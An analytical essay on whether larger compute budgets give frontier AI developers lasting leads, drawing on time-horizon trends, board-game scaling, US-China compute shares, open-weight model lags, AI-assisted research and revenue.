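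Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates rather than forecasts, and actual progress has been faster. Their trend puts the frontier at a time horizon of about three hours in early 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released around then, was about 12 hours. According to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with a historical average of about 210 days.

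That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains that METR's tests were nearly saturated, with few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Even a measure with no theoretical maximum can reach a ceiling if nobody has written harder questions. METR has since added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at work that requires judgement.

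The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

But each tenfold increase in task length may not require the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If there is another range of longer tasks that are about equally difficult, a small lead in ability could produce a huge lead in time horizon.

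METR's data also do not match the simple model of independent errors. In that model, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time is 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR found a ratio of about five, probably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Repeated attempts by one AI at the same task also tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian found that all attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.

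Task length has also grown faster than better next-token prediction alone can explain. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that error rates fall with compute in the same way as excess loss, so halving them takes about 90 times as much compute. At their growth rates for the frontier, task length would then grow by about 46% a year, whereas with a seven-month doubling time it more than triples. Training on the tasks themselves probably explains some of the difference. Errors compounding over steps can still explain why a lead in task length would last.

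### Can playing strength grow without limit?

Fogelson and colleagues suggest that strength in a game without draws may also be unbounded. A win rate cannot exceed 100%, but Bradley–Terry strength depends on the ratio of wins to losses, which has no upper limit. Against a fixed opponent, raising the win rate from 99% to 99.9% multiplies that ratio by about ten, and raising it again to 99.99% does the same.

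The rules of a game can limit how large a lead compute can give. In Hex, for example, a first mover who plays perfectly always wins. Suppose a fixed opponent plays with some randomness and has probability q of playing a perfect game when it moves first. Nobody can beat it in those games, so if the two sides take turns moving first, even a perfect player scores at most 1 - q/2 per game on average. Its ratio of wins to losses cannot exceed (2 - q)/q. If q is 1%, that ratio is 199, so no amount of compute can extend the lead beyond 920 Elo points.

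Random play has a positive q on any finite board, so it sets a limit of this kind. Jones put random play about 2,000 Elo points below perfect play on a nine-by-nine board, so it would win about one game in 100,000 against a perfect player. (The paper gives one in a million, which does not follow from the Elo formula.) Each tenfold increase in compute added 500 points, so about four of them were enough to go from random to perfect play. Jones trained a perfect player for this board in under three hours on one consumer graphics card, and a developer with a thousand cards could not have trained a better one.

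Strength is unbounded only against opponents who never play a perfect game from a winning position, such as a program that always makes the same losing mistake. A perfect player would win every game against that program, so the formula would give the player infinite strength. That result reflects the program's repeated mistake more than what compute can achieve.

Larger boards leave more room for a lead. In Jones's experiments, each step up in board size quadrupled the compute needed to start improving on random play and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The range over which extra compute helps therefore widened by a factor of about 1.75 with each step. Within that range, a tenfold increase in compute raised a player's rating by the same number of points on every board, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) also notes. A lead on any one board eventually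 disappears, but the rival with more compute can stay ahead indefinitely if both keep moving to larger boards.

Extra compute during play can also make up for less training. Jones found that an agent with ten times as much training compute needed only about a fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same level. A developer with a small training budget can therefore match a better-trained agent by using more compute in every game, if it has enough.

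### What could keep a lead open?

Both papers assume that better algorithms reach everybody. If the developer with the growing budget kept every improvement to itself, the fixed-budget developer would gain only from hardware. In the 2025 paper's equation, the difference in loss would then peak at 0.55 after 5.8 years, rather than at 0.20 after 3.3 years. After 20 years it would still be 0.30, compared with 0.012 if algorithms were shared. Fogelson and colleagues are right that any continuing shared progress is enough for eventual convergence, but it could take many decades.

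Compute can also help a developer find better algorithms, which neither paper models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI does more research, which leads to still more capable AI. METR studied this at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Davidson considers this strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of compute for experiments could slow it down.

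Faster algorithmic progress can raise the leader's peak advantage but add little to it in the long run. Suppose the richer developer's private research doubles its rate of algorithmic progress, so that its advantage in effective compute grows tenfold a year instead of 3.6-fold. The peak difference in loss rises from 0.20 to 0.30, but after ten years the difference is 0.10, compared with 0.09 without the speed-up. By then the leader has almost no excess loss left to remove, so the difference depends almost entirely on how fast the follower improves. This also explains why Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap changed little if the richer developer stopped increasing its spending after five years.

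This reasoning applies only to bounded measures. If AI research made the leader's compute grow faster than exponentially, its lead in task length would grow faster too. A lead might then last even on some measures that grow more slowly than log log C, because the theorem about them covers only cases where both developers' compute grows exponentially or as a power of time.

The training data may matter more than the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to both models learning from the same human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. They are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Fogelson and colleagues' proof uses the same function of compute for both developers, but developers who train in different ways may need different functions. The proof therefore does not rule out one developer's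 models levelling off at 85% on a test and the other's at 95%. This objection is strongest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can generate many practice problems.

Averaging loss over all text can also hide differences that matter in a conflict. Sums make up a tiny fraction of human writing, so a model that cannot do arithmetic may have only slightly higher loss than one that can. An opponent who knows about this weakness will exploit it. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that in such settings a rival with growing compute might keep pulling ahead by finding situations that the other has not mastered. They add that returns may still diminish as both sides approach perfect play. But software, unlike a board game, keeps changing as programmers write new code, which gives attackers new places to look for flaws.

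Even where convergence is certain, it may come too late to matter. On any bounded measure, the gap can widen for a time before it narrows, and the leading developer can use that time to win customers or hire researchers. Some rewards also go to whoever ranks first, however small the lead. Gundlach and colleagues call the delay a "governance window" and see a possible benefit in it, because a few large developers are easier to regulate than thousands of small ones. The delay would also give those few developers time to accumulate power.

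For dangerous capabilities, convergence could itself be the problem. If the harm comes from crossing a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the danger depends mainly on when everyone else reaches that threshold, and a frontier developer's progress beyond it makes little difference. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting a rival's access to advanced chips would delay such a capability but not prevent it, as long as the rival's effective compute keeps growing.

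## Is competition between frontier AI developers becoming less decisive?

If competition between AI developers were becoming less decisive, a lead in compute would bring a smaller lead in results than it used to. The evidence for this would be a gap in results that shrinks while the compute gap stays large, on a measure where the best systems still have room to improve. A shrinking gap on a nearly solved test is weak evidence, as are similar results from developers with similar amounts of compute.

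Results from chess cannot replace this evidence. Chess has fixed rules, and perfect play probably leads to a draw, so engines that stop making mistakes should draw. Nobody has found a best possible result in AI development, and customers who get one task done move on to harder ones. Two AI companies can also both grow in the same year, whereas chess players divide a single point. Chess is easier to test as well, because engine testers can give two copies of a program different amounts of time and have them play tens of thousands of games. AI developers differ in data, staff and methods as well as compute, and they release only a few major models a year.

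### Who has the compute?

The leading American developers have fairly similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Millions of H100 equivalents (90% range) | OpenAI's lead | Lead in months of growth |
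| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) | | |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) | 1.10 to 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) | 1.46 to 1 | 3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) | 1.75 to 1 | 5 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | 2.83 to 1 | 9 |

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years. The last column shows how long growth at that rate takes to produce each ratio. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic equaled about three months of growth at that rate.

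Even in board games, where more compute reliably makes a system stronger, a compute lead of 1.46 to 1 would not be decisive. With the exponents that researchers measured for Connect Four and Hex, it would give a lead of 36 to 86 Elo points, or an expected score of 55% to 62%. A developer's total compute is also only a rough guide to how much goes into a model, since about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers.

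The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may have narrowed since then. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI had committed about $50 billion for the whole year.

The United States and China are much further apart in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models, partly because of American export controls. The gap is wider when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies'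 share of the total computing power of leading AI chips at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and falling.

China is unlikely to close this gap soon by making its own chips, because its largest supplier, Huawei, is short of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an advantage in total computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

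The comparison between countries is therefore the better test of decisiveness, because the compute gap is large and shows no sign of closing.

### Have the gaps in results shrunk?

Chinese models have almost caught up with American ones on percentage scores. The Stanford AI Index 2026, a yearly survey of the field, puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, according to the website *US vs China*. In early 2023 the gap was between 17.5 and 31.6 points. But percentage scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gap could have shrunk without any change in the models' relative ability.

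The website also credits Arena's leaderboard. If the 2.7 is a percentage of an Arena rating, it depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. A model 2.7% below a rating of 1,500 trails by about 40 points, which gives it an expected score of 44%. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the same gap to 1.6% without changing any votes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses Ho and colleagues' joint ability scale, has no maximum. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October, which Epoch AI described as the closest Gemini had come to the frontier since February.

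These rankings differ from the order in the compute table. Anthropic, third in compute at the end of 2025, took the lead, while Google DeepMind, second in compute, had trailed for months. The compute gaps are small enough that differences in data, methods and release dates could easily outweigh them.

A small difference on the index can still reflect a real difference in capability. Epoch AI now calculates the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, whose published score is only three points lower. The 99% is the level of confidence that Astra is ahead, not the share of tasks it would win.

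The best evidence for a longer comparison with a large difference in compute is the gap between open-weight models and proprietary models, which companies sell access to without releasing the weights. The leading proprietary models are American and the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this gap is a rough proxy for the one between the two countries.

The gap has not shrunk on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI put the average gap at about seven points, or three months, in October 2025, and at eight points, or four months, for the period from January 2026. The difference between these estimates is too small to show that the gap is growing, but they don't support the convergence that the percentage scores suggest.

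The gap also depends on when it is measured. On 1 September 2026 the best open-weight model was only five ECI points behind, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which observes that the gap "resets every release cycle". SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* found the same pattern over several years. It divided the history of language models into eras, each with its own four tests, and set the era's best result on each test to 100. In the first era, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 averaged 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newer models and harder tests then widened the gap again, which a chart of that era alone would not show.

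### How many months behind?

Measuring the gap between models as a time lag avoids some of the problems of bounded scores. If an open-weight model reaches 96% on a test six months after a proprietary model did, the lag is six months, however flat the curve is at that score. Equivalent time odds serve the same purpose in chess. The measure fails only when a test is so nearly solved that chance decides which model reaches a given score first.

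*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as well to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind in 2026. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. These four releases show no clear trend.

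The lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. On 3 December the best open-weight model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 and was 93 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so the lag is partly due to openness and not only to nationality.

Other estimates of the lag range from two to ten months. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, and can choose between versions of a model based on their scores on those questions. If this inflates open-weight models' scores more than proprietary models' scores, benchmarks with public questions understate the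 lag.

Researchers disagree on when the lag was longest. The same post found the smallest gap in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different Artificial Analysis index, found the largest gap, nearly ten months, in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 came out. One strong release a few weeks later was enough to turn the largest gap into the smallest. By the second estimate, the lag has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months.

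Extrapolating such a fall is risky. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend on one index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka published the 93-day figure that day. Dborin's own average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

### When a constant lag hides a growing gap

A follower can stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in ability. If the leader improves by g points a month and the follower lags by L months, the gap is about g × L points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A four-month lag therefore now means a gap of nearly twice as many points. If an open-weight developer had halved its lag over the same period, its gap in points would have stayed about the same.

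Task length behaves differently, because it grows by a constant ratio. Mozilla fitted METR's data on the length of software tasks that models can complete, and found that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind proprietary ones. Since the length doubles every 5.5 months for proprietary models, the leader can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If the leader can handle 12-hour tasks, the follower can handle tasks of about 7 hours. If both kept doubling every 5.5 months, after a year they would reach about 54 and 31 hours. The lag and the ratio would be unchanged, but the difference would have grown from 5 hours to 23.

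Mozilla's figures can also be used to argue for convergence. The length of task that open-weight models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for the leading models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But this is the same kind of extrapolation as Dborin's, and METR's estimates for the leading models are imprecise.

An index point also has no fixed value in task length. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it noted that five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's task length. By that rule, the eight-point gap would be a threefold difference, well above Mozilla's 1.74. The rule may be out of date.

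### How do followers stay so close?

China is much less far behind the United States in model performance than in compute. It has a seventh of the American total of AI compute, which puts it roughly two years behind if we go by the growth in the world's additions of compute, about 2.5-fold a year. Its best models are between two and ten months behind. The comparison is loose, because no developer trains with a whole country's chips and American data centres serve customers worldwide. Still, something other than compute must be helping the followers.

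Imitation is one reason followers can catch up with leading developers. A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and so skip some of the work of discovering how to produce them. Followers can also adopt published methods, and knowing that something is possible helps them avoid using compute on ideas that lead nowhere.

Scarcity has also pushed Chinese companies to use compute more efficiently. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes them as trying to get more performance from limited resources and to make their models cheaper to run. Costs also fall over time for everyone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Gundlach and colleagues predicted this quick convergence for people who only run models.

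A developer that trains its model on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation, can get close to the leader. But it has no better model to learn from once it draws level, and the leader can try to cut off its access. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as American companies crack down on distillation and export controls continue. If the lag grows that much, Chinese models' recent closeness to American ones will have depended partly on access that American companies could withdraw.

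Unreleased models can also make the race look closer than it is. Raschka's method counts only models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company tests a model internally for two months and an open-weight developer releases its model immediately, a public lag of 64 days means a real lag of about four months. An open-weight developer may also hold back its best model, which would make the real lag shorter.

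### Two refutations in one month

Open research problems have no maximum score, so they avoid the ceiling of ordinary tests. In October 2026, AI systems from two companies settled the same famous problem, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each.

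OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof, on 26 October (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic also posted a refutation, and its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. These dates don't establish which company made the discovery first, because OpenAI's is the date of release, not discovery.

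The near tie is some evidence that the two companies' unreleased models had similar ability. If the slower company had needed another year on average after the first solution, with the same chance of success each day, it would have had only about an 8% chance of finishing within a month. An expected wait of a few weeks or months fits the dates much better. However, the dates may also be close because the companies started on the problem at about the same time, or heard that their rival was making progress. People also remember this problem because two companies solved it at nearly the same time, so it does not show how often one company solves a problem that the other cannot.

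Both companies solved the problem, so they tie if the result is scored as a test, but only the first to solve it wins if it is scored as a race. A lead of a few days could bring that company most of the credit, or a patent if the discovery were a drug. In Loury's model of a patent race, a company that is twice as likely as its rival to succeed on any given day comes first two thirds of the time, however soon the other follows. As models improve and solve problems sooner, the delay between first and second could shrink to days without changing which company usually comes first.

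Many problems also remain unsolved, including P versus NP in Fortnow's field, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Performance on a single problem reaches a ceiling once the problem is solved, but the supply of harder problems doesn't seem to have a limit.

### Does AI research widen the lead?

If better models speed up the research that leads to the next models, a small lead could grow by itself. The developers' own reports differ on how much models have sped up research so far.

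Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

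Both statements could be true. Progress may get harder as models improve, so that developers need AI's help just to keep the rate steady. The interview may also refer to newer work than the October report does. But the report rests on measurements, which are stronger evidence than a general remark in an interview. METR, by contrast, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, so the effect may differ between companies.

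OpenAI's agents still have much room to improve on research tasks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October they completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If the tasks stayed equally hard, that is a gain of about one unit of ability in seven months under the formula from item response theory. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users.

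At these levels, the tasks are still hard enough to reveal differences between systems. A rival one unit ahead would have completed about 70% of the two-to-four-hour tasks instead of 46%, and researchers would notice this in their daily work. Epoch AI also found room for improvement when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short articles. It judged that the models could not yet automate the organisation.

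Compute may matter more as agents take over research, because running them is expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Epoch AI found that researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. A developer that cannot pay for this much use would get less help from agents, even with an equally good model. But nobody has shown how much faster a lab progresses when it runs twice as many agents.

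As long as the leader keeps accelerating, the loop would widen the gap in ability, even if the lag in months stayed the same. A follower four months behind might get the same research assistance four months later and improve as fast as the leader had, but the leader would by then be improving faster.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend Epoch AI had fitted to earlier reasoning models, as would be expected if progress were accelerating. Epoch AI cautions that this is only one data point.

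### Similar models, unequal businesses

Commercial results are far more lopsided than test results. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, although their best models are only months behind. If a sevenfold difference in compute produced this tenfold difference in revenue, the exponent in Tullock's function would be about 1.2, making the commercial race much more decisive than the technical race appears. This figure is only illustrative, because revenue also funds compute and the two ratios cover different sets of companies.

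Revenue can also diverge between companies whose models are close. In an earlier forecast, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since reaching an annual rate of $1 billion, compared with 3.4-fold for OpenAI. It projected that Anthropic's revenue could overtake OpenAI's by mid-2026, although Anthropic's growth had already slowed to sevenfold a year when it made the forecast. By August 2026, SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of more than $65 billion.

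The argument for convergence in business is that similar models become a commodity, which customers buy on price. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leader on an Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. If buyers saw the two as interchangeable, the more expensive model should lose most of its customers.

Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open-weight models, argues that open models cut costs sharply once they can do a given task, but that the best proprietary models keep making more valuable tasks possible. On this view, open models are always competing for work that proprietary models could already do. The newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will gain ground in repetitive automation. It also says proprietary developers could stay ahead because they can train directly on feedback from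 their users and have the revenue to pay for further investment.

Revenue understates how widely people use open-weight models, because anyone can run one without paying its developer. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. The American lead in compute therefore helps Chinese developers reach customers, as well as helping American developers train better models. Chinese companies may also have different goals. Brookings describes a focus on adoption and on putting AI into the physical world, and neither index scores nor software revenue would measure success there.

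For security, the lag of open-weight models may matter more than the lead at the frontier. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of how far these models trail in cyberattack skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the lag had fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag in the upper part of the newer range. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare using the best proprietary models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

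That time can run out while the proprietary leaders are still well ahead. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, analyzed Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A better proprietary model might have done this faster or more cheaply, but that would not have made Firefox users any safer.
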